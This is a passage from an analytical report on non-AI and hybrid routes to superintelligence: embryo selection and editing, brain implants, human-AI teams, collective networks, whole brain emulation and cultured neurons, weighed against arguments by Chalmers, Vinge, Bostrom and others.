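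The main obstacle to iterated embryo selection is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. In 2016 Japanese researchers turned mouse skin cells into eggs and bred healthy, fertile mice from them (de Araujo, 2020, *The Ethics of Genetic Cognitive Enhancement*). Conception, a company backed by Sam Altman, is trying to make human eggs from blood cells, but City News Service's *Super babies?* describes such work as early research. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that the first baby from stem-cell-derived sperm or eggs would be born by 2033, according to *iterated embryo selection*, an undated encyclopaedia entry. Iterated selection would require making such cells many times in a row, with errors small enough that the last embryo is still healthy.

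### Rewriting the genome

Editing needs only one embryo, because scientists could in principle put any variant into it. But intelligence depends on thousands of variants, each with a very small effect. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* assumes that five edits would be safe and that each would add 0.2 points. It also gives a variant in a score as little as a 10 per cent chance of being a real cause, rather than a neighbour inherited along with one. At that rate, five edits would add 0.1 points on average. Selection avoids this problem because a neighbour that reliably accompanies the real cause predicts just as well.

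In 2018, the scientist He Jiankui edited the embryos of twin girls in China to try to make them immune to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, largely because the method was still far from safe or reliable. Editing could become much more powerful if scientists learned to make thousands of accurate changes at once. They might also build whole chromosomes from scratch, which would let them set every known variant to its best version. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* very loosely suggests that whole human genomes could be synthesized by 2030 to 2040, though making the DNA would be only the first step towards a healthy child.

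### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

The philosopher David Pearce argued that editing could lead to an explosion like Good's, with people in place of machines. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, reasoned as follows:

1. Parents will choose and later design their children's genes, and more intelligent children will grow up to design better genes for their own children. Pearce expected this to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, too slow for what he called a "BioSingularity".
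2. Later this century, adults will also be able to edit the genes in their own bodies, so improvement will no longer have to wait for a new generation.
3. Edits that improve people's thinking will make them better at planning the next edits.
4. Software, including narrow AI, will simulate the effects of an edit before anyone tries it, so people will not need to master the genetic code themselves.
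5. The rewriting of genomes will therefore grow exponentially until it produces biological superintelligence.

Pearce thought drugs could not drive the process, because they wear off and any benefits do not accumulate.

The third step is the weakest. Many genes that affect intelligence probably have much of their effect while the brain is forming, so changing them in an adult may achieve little. Pearce's own example also shows how one edit can create a need for another. Mice with extra copies of a gene for a certain brain receptor learn better but also seem to feel more pain. A person who copied the change might add a second edit to dull the pain, and then have to deal with the second edit's side effects.

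Learning which edits work also takes time. Pearce admitted that proper trials in humans would last decades and expected enthusiasts to experiment on themselves instead. But someone who changes several genes at once can't easily tell which change helped. Software could shorten the process only if it predicted very accurately how new genes would affect a human brain. Much of the improvement would then come from the software, and the intelligence explosion would be only partly biological. Pearce would accept this, since he expected humans and narrow AI to improve each other and thought the contrast between biological and artificial intelligence might be false.

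### Whether the easy gains run out

Ordinary reproduction is not what Chalmers called an extendible method, and the table of gains shows that choosing one embryo from a larger batch barely counts as one. Iterated selection and large-scale editing are much more extendible because they can combine useful variants that no person has ever had together.

A simple model shows why existing genetic variants might take people far beyond the present human range. Suppose 1,000 variants affect intelligence equally, everyone inherits two copies of each gene, and each copy has an even chance of being the better version. An average person has 1,000 of the 2,000 possible better copies, with a standard deviation of about 22. A genome with all 2,000 would be about 45 standard deviations above the average. That figure is not a literal prediction, because the model assumes that effects that are small and independent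 in living people will keep adding up far outside the observed range.

In a 1998 discussion of Vinge's singularity, the economist Robin Hanson argued that enhancing intelligence will become harder and harder once people have used the easy methods. The record outside genetics supports him. *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, notes that IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, but that the rise may be ending. Better nutrition may explain part of the rise, and a child who already eats well gains little from eating better. Bostrom also considered drugs an unpromising way to raise intelligence.

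Genetic enhancement is at a different stage, since almost none of its potential gains have been realized. This answers Hanson's objection for the first steps but not for an unlimited series of them. When the useful existing variants run out, scientists will have to invent new ones, and they won't be able to learn what those variants do by studying existing populations. Extending the method would then be as hard as any other research on the brain. Chalmers's argument requires gains to continue only until they reach superintelligence, so it depends on whether the existing variants last that long.

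### People smarter than anyone alive

An IQ score ranks a person against other people, whereas height is measured on an absolute scale. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest among eight billion people should be about 195. A gain of 130 points would give an average child a score of 230, which no one has and which has no agreed meaning.

Bostrom thought that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. Such people would satisfy Vinge's definition, which requires only greater-than-human intelligence, if "human" means humans as they are now. Chalmers also used present-day humans as the baseline, because otherwise enhanced humans could never exceed human intelligence. They could still fall far short of superintelligence, which for Chalmers meant being about as far above humans as humans are above mice.

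One participant in the *SRG 4* discussion argued that even a person far more able than von Neumann could not be an expert in every field, because they would not have time to learn them all. A large population could divide the fields among its members, as scientists do now, but the group, rather than any one member, would then be superintelligent. The evidence that there could be people smarter than anyone alive is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a single biological brain could be superintelligent.

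### A loop that takes a generation

Another participant restated Good's argument, replacing the machine that designs machines with an "ultraintelligent person" who improves people. The same reasoning applies and has the same weakness, because being more intelligent than everyone else doesn't guarantee the ability to make someone more intelligent again. However, the 49 generations in Chalmers's example would take 1,225 years if each lasted 25 years, whereas he expected AI to make the same progress within decades.

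Iterated selection speeds up breeding but not this loop, because the embryos must grow up before they can do research. Suppose that ten rounds of selection take five years and the resulting children need another 25 to become scientists. Each turn of the loop then takes 30 years, however clever the scientists are. If every turn doubled the pace of research, that pace would grow by about 2.3 per cent a year, which is similar to ordinary economic growth. Because the turns would stay the same length, rather than getting shorter as in the speed explosion, the pace of research would not approach infinity at a finite date.

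Even if each cycle of enhancement is slow, the first could bring a large jump in ability. The first generation from ten rounds of selection might be far more capable than any earlier scientists, and they could work on problems other than human genes. That would fit Chalmers's view that enhancement with a biological core is at best a first stage. He expected people eventually to replace the biological core or design wholly new systems. Neurons are much slower than digital processors. Bostrom put their peak firing rate at about 200 times a second, while a modern processor takes about two billion steps a second.

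Pearce answered that enhanced people could connect their brains closely to chips and gain their speed without giving up biology. Such implants go beyond biological enhancement and fall under Vinge's third route.

If digital computers can't reach superintelligence, the second stage would have to use something else, such as the device Chalmers imagined that exploits whatever brains can do that computers can't. A critic who relies on the limits of digital computers would have to show that enhanced scientists could not build such a device.

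## Superintelligence through brain implants and networks of people and machines

Implants and networks work on adults, so they avoid the long wait that slows genetic enhancement. If they led to superintelligence, premise 2 would fail in a second way, because the superhuman intellect would be a person joined to a machine, or a large group of people and machines, rather than a machine alone.

### Vinge's case for amplification

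Vinge began his case for intelligence amplification by observing that people can do more with the intelligence they have whenever they can find or share information more easily. Everyone who improves a search tool or a network is therefore working on amplification, usually without knowing it. He expected amplification to be easier than pure AI because it starts from a mind that already works, while AI researchers would first have to find out what a mind is. In the original text of his essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he added that the Internet might bring about the singularity first. He thought system administrators already relied on the "group mind" of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, to keep their computers running.

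Starting with a working mind helps only if engineers can access its workings, and mostly they can't. Vinge's argument also doesn't account for how engineers built today's AI models, which they trained on huge amounts of human writing without first discovering how people think. AI, like amplification, therefore builds on solutions humans have already found, so amplification loses much of its advantage.

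In *Signs of the Singularity*, a 2008 essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, Vinge expanded his list to five scenarios and expected some combination of them.

| Scenario | What becomes superhuman | Role of computers |
|---|---|---|
| AI | A computer system | They are the mind |
| Intelligence amplification | A person with a very close interface to a computer | They are part of the mind |
| Biomedical | A person with an improved brain | They help with the research |
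| Internet | Humanity with its networks, computers and databases | They are part of the mind |
| Digital Gaia | The network of tiny processors embedded in everyday objects | They are the mind |

Vinge thought people could argue indefinitely about whether the Internet scenario had happened, since there might be no visible superhuman being. Digital Gaia would be harder to deny because the everyday world would become so strange. It is close to the AI scenario because its mind contains no people and runs on microprocessors, so it would be artificial superintelligence spread across many digital computers. Only the biomedical scenario and the two that combine people with machines could refute premise 2.

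### What implants read and write

A brain implant of the kind now in trials has fine electrodes in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The electrodes pick up electrical pulses from nearby neurons, and a program called a decoder learns which patterns of pulses go with which intended movements. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, records from the areas that control the hands and arms. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a paralysed participant starts by trying to move a hand, and after a few minutes can steer a computer cursor without thinking about the hand.

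Researchers measure control of a computer through a brain implant in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a correct choice among 1,024 squares on a screen conveys 10 bits. Three participants in a 2017 Stanford study reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. By January 2026, Neuralink had 21 participants, and several had matched the 8 to 10 bits per second that Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives for an able-bodied person using a mouse.

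The record in October 2026 was 11.32 bits a second, set by one participant. That would be about 68 correct choices a minute on a screen of 1,024 squares. Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга*, cautioned that such records are hard to compare because laboratories use different tasks and ways of counting. The reduced calibration time that came with the advance behind the record may matter more to patients. Signals from single neurons drift, so decoders lose accuracy and need retuning. Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings, and some users then needed ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day.

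Implants have also restored language. One paralysed participant typed 22 words a minute with 1.6 per cent of the words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. In *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, Constantin (2026) describes a man with the nerve disease ALS who used another implant to speak with 99 per cent accuracy over two years of daily use. These gains matter greatly to the patients, but they bring them closer to ordinary human ability, and nobody has yet used an implant to think better than a healthy person.

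In 1993, Vinge thought that even 100 bits a second would be very useful to stroke patients, and that such slow links were feasible because the brain could learn to use imprecisely placed electrodes. The 2026 record is about a ninth of that rate. Hardware can carry more, as Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports over 200 bits a second for the company's device, but this benchmark measures the interface, not how fast a person can decide what to send.

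Writing to the brain is further behind than reading from it. Electrodes can make neurons fire, and doctors use this stimulation to treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. Researchers have also used it to create sensations of touch that help a person control a robotic arm. Neuralink's implant for blind people was waiting for regulatory approval in January 2026, and Musk expected its resolution to be low at first, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*.

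Vinge foresaw that brain implants would be difficult to build. He estimated that a link into the optic nerve could carry about a million bits a second, but only if surgeons placed a vast web of electrodes with extreme precision. Adding a new pathway to the brain would be much harder than using an existing one. He suggested experiments on animal embryos, with the electrodes in place while the brain was still forming, so that it might grow to use them.

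Skills would also be hard to transfer. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) considers copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles, senses and past practice, all of which differ from the first's. Stimulation might speed up learning, but the body would still have to learn. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts or abstract ideas into the brain, the kind of input a superhuman thinker would most need.

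### Ten bits a second

Even a perfect implant might not speed people up much. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, whatever the task. They counted only information that changes the outcome, so how hard a typist presses the keys doesn't count. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and each character of English carries roughly one bit because the context makes most letters easy to guess.

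The senses take in about a billion bits a second. One eye has about six million cone cells, which detect colour, and *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* puts the output of each at about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion for the whole eye. Something in the brain reduces this input to a much slower stream of decisions, and the slowdown seems to happen before any signal reaches the hands or the mouth. Meister therefore told Scientific American that Musk could communicate with a computer no faster through a brain link than over the telephone.

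The exact number is open to dispute. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a measurement of 39 bits a second for speech across 17 languages. It also cites an objection by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the low limit fits deliberate thought but not the unconscious control of movement, which handles far more information. Neither point helps the case for implants much, because 39 bits a second is still tiny next to what a computer can exchange, and the thinking that matters for science and engineering is mostly deliberate.

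However, Zheng and Meister measured people acting through their bodies, and inner thought might run faster. *Living Together* (2017) very roughly estimates that a human brain computes about 10¹⁶ times as much as it can communicate, while for a computer the ratio is about 10. An implant that reached even a small part of this activity would be very useful. Jiang doubts that most of it consists of messages the person wants to send. Much of it is words they considered and rejected, or movements they prepared and cancelled. They would still have to pick out and confirm what they meant, which may be about as slow as speaking. Nobody has yet measured how fast inner thought runs.

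A short question can start hours of computation, so a low bit rate also doesn't limit what a person and a machine can achieve together. It does limit how much of the thinking comes from the person. Paradromics drew the awkward conclusion that if thought is slower than the body, the thinking itself may be the best candidate for replacement. If the machine took over the thinking, it would be doing most of the work, and the pair would resemble an AI serving a client more than an amplified human.

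### Vinge's test case: chess

In 1993, when chess programs could already beat almost everyone, Vinge proposed that tournaments admit teams of a human and a computer to test whether the two could produce "something even better".

Garry Kasparov, then the world's top chess player, took up the idea of people and computers playing together after he lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the computers cancelled out his advantage in calculation. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three computers at once, beating teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that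 a good way of working with a machine could matter more than the strength of the player or the computer.

So Vinge was right for perhaps fifteen years, while a team of a person and a program could clearly beat either one alone. As the programs improved, the human contribution shrank. Correspondence players may now consult engines for days over each move, and nearly every game at the top level ends in a draw, which makes it hard to show that the person adds anything. In faster games, a player who overrules a leading engine is usually making a mistake.

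### People with AI against the better of the two

Chess is a narrow game with fixed rules, and people might remain useful for longer at other tasks. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They asked separately whether a person with AI did better than the person alone and whether the pair did better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

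People working with an AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than the better of the two partners, by 0.23. The pairs tended to beat both partners when the people were stronger than the AI, and to fall short of the AI when it was stronger. In one experiment on sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent and the AI 73 per cent, but together they scored only 69 per cent. Pairs tended to do worse than the better partner when making decisions. They did better when creating something, such as a text, though few of the experiments tested this.

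The second test is so hard because, to beat the AI, a person has to recognise the particular questions on which it is wrong, and someone who could do that reliably would often have known the answers anyway. Suppose a person answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI answers 90 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They would disagree on 26 per cent of the questions. If the person always picked the right answer when they disagreed, the pair would score 98 per cent. If the person settled disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair would score 85 per cent, which is worse than the AI alone.

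Later experiments with language models fit the same pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo, Hom and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors on difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues, 2025) found a wider gap among 1,298 members of the public. Language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of test cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent. Users left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the models' answers.

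Results are better for open-ended work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave product-development problems to 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. One person with AI produced solutions about as good as those of two people without it. The experiment did not test AI working alone, so it shows that AI amplified what a person could do, but not whether the person was still needed.

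All these studies used older models. Newer ones might be better at drawing information out of their users, which would narrow the gap that Bean and colleagues found. But if the pattern in Vaccaro's data holds, pairs gain most on tasks where the human is the stronger partner, and there will be fewer of those tasks as AI improves. Training people to work with AI, as Cramton and Stephen had trained themselves, could slow this decline. The evidence supports amplification as a way to make people more capable, but it gives little reason to expect that a human and an AI together will keep outperforming AI alone.

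### The Global Brain

A very large network might succeed where pairs do not. Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, went further than Vinge in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to Chalmers. He argued that superhuman intelligence can emerge only across a self-organising network of people, computers and other technology, which he called the Global Brain. He reasoned that intelligence depends on rich contact with the world, which an isolated program lacks.

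In this picture, people resemble neurons and the links between web pages resemble the connections between neurons. Those connections grow stronger with use, so links could too. Heylighen and his colleague Johan Bollen tried this in the 1990s with a website of 150 common English nouns. Visitors repeatedly chose the word most closely related to the one on the screen, and the site moved popular links up the list. The links settled into a sensible map of associations that nobody had designed.

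The experiment shows that a network can organise knowledge without a central planner, as Wikipedia has since done on a far larger scale. It doesn't show superhuman intelligence, because the visitors already knew, for example, that "knowledge" goes with "education". A Global Brain would also have to solve problems that its members couldn't solve by dividing the work in the usual way.

A 1999 chess game gives some idea of how hard it is to get superintelligence from a network of people and machines. Kasparov played against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who discussed each move online, with computers to help, and then voted. The World played far better than its average member could have and held out for 62 moves, but Kasparov won. Voting works well for combining the opinions of many people who each know a little, but less well for a long plan, where each step depends on understanding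 the last.

### Whether a network is one intellect

This is not an obstacle if only results matter. Bostrom counted *collective superintelligence* as a form of superintelligence and set a deliberately high standard for it: a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance across many general domains vastly exceeds that of any present system. Humanity as a whole already knows and does far more than any individual, and Vinge (2005) called it a greater-than-human source of wisdom in a talk. Yet science has worked as a large collective for centuries without setting off an intelligence explosion. If the standard were lowered so that existing networks met it, superintelligence of this kind would not necessarily lead to a singularity.

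A stricter view is that a single intellect needs a certain unity. In *Can Machines Be Conscious?* (2008), the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi illustrated this with a camera whose sensor has a million light detectors. Each detector works independently, so together they are no smarter than one. They were writing about consciousness, and a network could be intelligent without being conscious, but their example still shows why merely adding members to a network doesn't create a mind.

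Vinge suggested that the bandwidth of a connection might distinguish self from others. By that test, today's networks consist of many minds, because people on the Internet still exchange ideas at the speed of reading and speech, whereas about 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a human brain. Fast implants could eventually make the distinction less clear, if it turns out that one brain can send thoughts to another.

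### Avoiding AI without avoiding computers

A superintelligent network, or a superintelligent person with an implant, would refute premise 2 in its ordinary meaning, because neither is a wholly built system. Chalmers would call the person with the implant artificial, but that is a difference in labels. More importantly, both routes still use digital machines and, as Vinge recognised, depend on better computer hardware. If chips stopped improving, both intelligence amplification and AI would be held back, but people could still breed cleverer scientists.

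Arguments about what digital computers can never do don't necessarily rule out these routes. If human insight relies on some ability that no program can have, a person with an implant keeps that ability, and the computer adds memory and speed. The combination could then exceed any unaided human, even though a computer alone could not.

Human insight would then be the limiting factor, and its supply grows slowly. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, noted that the human side of a network can't exceed a few billion people, while the machine side has much more room to grow. If every important step has to wait for a person, people become the kind of weak link that holds back growth in the economic models. A critic could therefore concede that amplified humans might become superintelligent and still deny that they would set off runaway growth. If computers can eventually do everything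 the humans contribute, however, people would remain involved only by choice, and amplification would become a route to AI.

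## Brain emulation and artificial minds that are not digital computers

A wholly artificial system need not be digital. Examples include living neurons grown on a chip in a laboratory and chips that compute with continuously varying currents. A superintelligence of either kind would also make premise 2 false.

*Whole brain emulation* means running a detailed copy of a particular brain's workings on a computer. An emulation is artificial and digital, so it can't refute premise 2, and anything that kept digital computers from reaching superintelligence would keep emulations from reaching it too. But engineers would be copying a mind that evolution and a lifetime of learning had already produced, not designing one, so emulation could work even if every attempt to write or train an intelligent program failed.

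### From a brain to a program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation need only give the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer very well, but if it were asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one, because the diary holds far less information than the writer's brain.

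Making an emulation takes four steps:

1. *Scan.* Researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Alternatively, they swell the tissue with a polymer to as much as twenty times its size, so that light microscopes can pick out single synapses, the junctions between neurons.
2. *Reconstruct.* Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a *connectome*, a map of all the neurons and their connections.
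3. *Model.* Researchers give each neuron an equation for how it responds to its inputs, and set the numbers in the equation from recordings of living brains.
4. *Run.* A computer steps all the equations forward together, while a simulated body or a robot supplies the senses and carries out the movements.

Modelling is the hardest step. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strong they are, how long a signal takes to cross them, or how easily each neuron fires. Recordings could supply some of this information, but nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Even for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover half. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the main obstacle is that the worm twists and swings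 its head too fast for software to keep track of the cells.

### The emulation argument, premise by premise

Chalmers's main argument for expecting human-level AI was based on brain emulation. Its premises were that the brain is a machine, that humans will be able to emulate it before long, and that the emulation would be AI.

Biology supports the first premise, since every other organ appears to consist of parts that obey laws. The premise would be false if a nonphysical mind intervened in the brain in a way that nobody could copy. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he saw little evidence for such an intervention, though he did not consider the matter entirely settled.

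The second premise assumes that computers can simulate physical processes to any desired accuracy. Penrose denies this for the brain. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build an AI that is not a computer, but this defends only the possibility of artificial intelligence, not of digital emulation. A more practical objection is that the brain may be too complex to copy any time soon. Responding to a critic who raised this, Chalmers allowed until the end of this century for simulating cells, their connections and the way these change, another century for any remaining structure, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were rough guesses. He also thought that researchers might copy the brain by brute force without much theory of intelligence, then develop that theory by experimenting on the copy.

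The third premise is close to true by definition, because a good enough emulation would behave much as the original brain did, and Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour alone for this argument. The emulation could invent the same things whether or not it was conscious.

The argument makes a strong case that emulation is possible but a weak one for when it might happen, and it only reaches human-level intelligence. Better copying adds no further intelligence, so going beyond that level requires another method. Chalmers suggested running emulations on faster hardware or in large groups, modifying them, or studying them to learn how thinking works. Modification looks the most promising of these for superintelligence, because he did not count speed alone as intelligence. Modifying an emulation would also be far easier than improving a living brain, because an experimenter could save a copy,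 change one thing, compare the two versions, and undo the change if it did harm. Pearce's enthusiasts would have none of these options when editing several of their own genes at once.

### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Emulations might transform the world without becoming any smarter. *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a scenario in which emulated humans, or "ems," do nearly all the work. It takes decades to raise and train a human expert, but a company could copy a trained em as easily as any other large file. The workforce could then grow as fast as factories could make computers for it. Competition would push wages down to about the cost of running an em, and most ems would be copies of a few hundred unusually productive people. Hanson expected a typical em to think roughly a thousand times faster than a human, and the economy to double every month or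 so.

An economy that doubles monthly grows about 4,000-fold in a year. This would be a singularity in the wider sense, but it would not require anyone to be superintelligent or to have designed an AI. It would restore the old loop in which more people produced more technology, but the population would grow through computer manufacturing instead of births. Biological humans might not be able to follow what was happening. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, expected people outside a fast virtual society to passively watch a huge and incomprehensible transformation of matter.

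Hanson also argued from history. As Hutter reports it, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Growth sped up about 280-fold and then 60-fold, and another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But two jumps are too few to establish a pattern, so the forecast depends mostly on whether copying minds would be cheap.

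Running a whole brain emulation would be extremely expensive at present. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that one human emulation running at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips, a type of processor widely used for AI. At 20,000 chips per emulation, all the AI computing power expected in the world by the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations. If renting each chip costs $2 an hour, an emulated worker would cost $40,000 an hour. That price would have to halve about ten times before emulations could compete with people who earn $40 an hour, and fall further to compete with AI systems that already do much of the same work for less.

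### Which brains researchers have mapped and modelled

The table gives the state of the field, mostly as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete, for several individuals | Crawling and simple responses |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete, for both sexes | Feeding and grooming circuits, part of vision |
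| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections unfinished in 2025 | Some eye movements, holding position in moving water |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 per cent of the brain | Activity in parts of the visual cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | Tests of scale only |

The newest complete map covers the more than 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Researchers published it in a journal on 3 September 2026, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The nerve cord works like a spinal cord, so researchers can now follow signals from the brain towards the muscles.

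The best evidence that a wiring map can yield behaviour comes from an earlier map of a female fly's brain. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of that brain in which every neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass the same threshold. They set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses multiplied by one constant, the only number they had to fit. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. Of the 164 predictions they compared with experiments, 91 per cent were right.

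That is impressive for such a crude model, but most of the virtual brain was inactive during these tests, and it could not fly, court or learn. Success with flies may also not predict success with mammals. Wiring varies little from one fly to the next and largely determines what the brain does, but Mineault points out that much of the mammalian cortex's function comes from learning.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected Shiu's model to a simulated body, which then performed several behaviours. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company planned to emulate a mouse within two years but had not released the part that linked the brain to the body. That link is the weak point because the original scan covered only the brain, so nobody could trace the real motor neurons. The system instead matched brain signals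 to the body model's own movement patterns, according to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*.

The male map fills this particular gap, and soon after its publication people were posting videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault looked at the code where he could find it and concluded that most of these projects did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber said it had been overtrained on a single track. In other cases, a flexible program on top of the connectome had learned the task, and the connectome was irrelevant.

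In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The model fell far short of emulating a person because the team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

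### When a mouse or a human might follow

The cost of brain mapping is falling fast. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and that having people correct the map would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Since then Google has released software that cuts the correction work about eightyfold. Schons now thinks a mouse connectome is possible in about five years for $100 million.

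He expects a good emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons in three to eight years. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows that the costs could be up to ten times higher, and that the mouse could take up to ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. The first human emulation would probably combine data from many brains rather than copy one person's. Optimistic predictions in this field have a bad record. In a 2009 lecture, the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*.

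Schons's estimates may also leave out the hardest part, which is modelling how synapses change as the brain learns. Nearly all current models have fixed connections, while real synapses change over minutes, hours and days. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that an emulation without these changes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. The rules governing these changes are hard to discover because a detailed scan destroys the brain, so nobody can scan the same synapses before and after learning. Hanson's economy and Chalmers's second method both need emulations that can do research, which would be difficult without new memories.

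By the time anyone solves this, designed AI will probably have reached human level. The post expects that within 20 years, and probably within ten. Advanced AI would then speed up emulation, but only partly, because preparing tissue and growing neurons for experiments take months however capable the AI is. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* also concludes that emulations are not a competitive starting point for building superintelligence. This seems right for the next two decades, but it would be less convincing if governments halted the development of designed AI and allowed neuroscience to continue.

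### Living neurons on a chip

Non-digital machines might differ from digital computers in speed, energy use or which functions they can compute. Only the last difference would get around a mathematical limit on digital computers.

| Machine | Digital? | Possible gain | New computable functions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultured neurons | No | Energy, perhaps faster learning from few examples | Only if brains use a process no program can follow |
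| Neuromorphic chips | Many are | Energy, sometimes speed | No |
| Analogue chips | No | Energy and speed | Not with real, noisy parts |
| Quantum computers | No | Speed, on certain problems | No |

The best-known experiment with cultured neurons is DishBrain, which Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs reported in 2022. They grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected the grid to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrical pulses signaled the ball's position through which electrodes fired and how often. Activity in two other regions of the culture moved the paddle up or down.

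The team could not reward the cells with food, so they used predictable signals instead. When the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a brief, regular signal. When it missed, they received four seconds of random stimulation. This design draws on a theory that neurons reorganise themselves to make their input easier to predict, which the cells could do here only by hitting the ball. Rallies grew longer within about five minutes of play, though the trained cultures still played poorly. Cultures that got no feedback did not improve in this way.

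Other groups let ordinary software do part of the learning. In 2023 Hongwei Cai and colleagues converted sound recordings into electrical pulses and fed them to a brain organoid, a small ball of brain tissue grown from stem cells. A simple program learned to use the tissue's responses to tell which of eight people had spoken a vowel. Accuracy rose with training from about 51 to 78 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. In 2026 *New Scientist* reported that about 200,000 neurons on a Cortical Labs chip had learned to play the shooting game Doom, better than random play but far worse than a good human. Results like these raise the question Mineault asked about the virtual flies: how much of the skill is in the neurons, and how much is in the software around them?

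Living tissue is attractive for its energy efficiency, since a whole human brain runs on about 20 watts. But cultured neurons are no faster than those in a human brain, which has about 100,000 times as many neurons as DishBrain. Larger pieces of tissue die at the centre unless they have something like a blood supply. Cultures live for months, and nobody can copy what one has learned into another, so they lack the ease of copying that makes ems so powerful. Their abilities are far below those of a mouse, let alone a superintelligence. In theory, cultures have an advantage if brains rely on a process that no program can reproduce, because cultured neurons probably have it already and engineers would not need to understand it first.

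### Neuromorphic, analogue and quantum hardware

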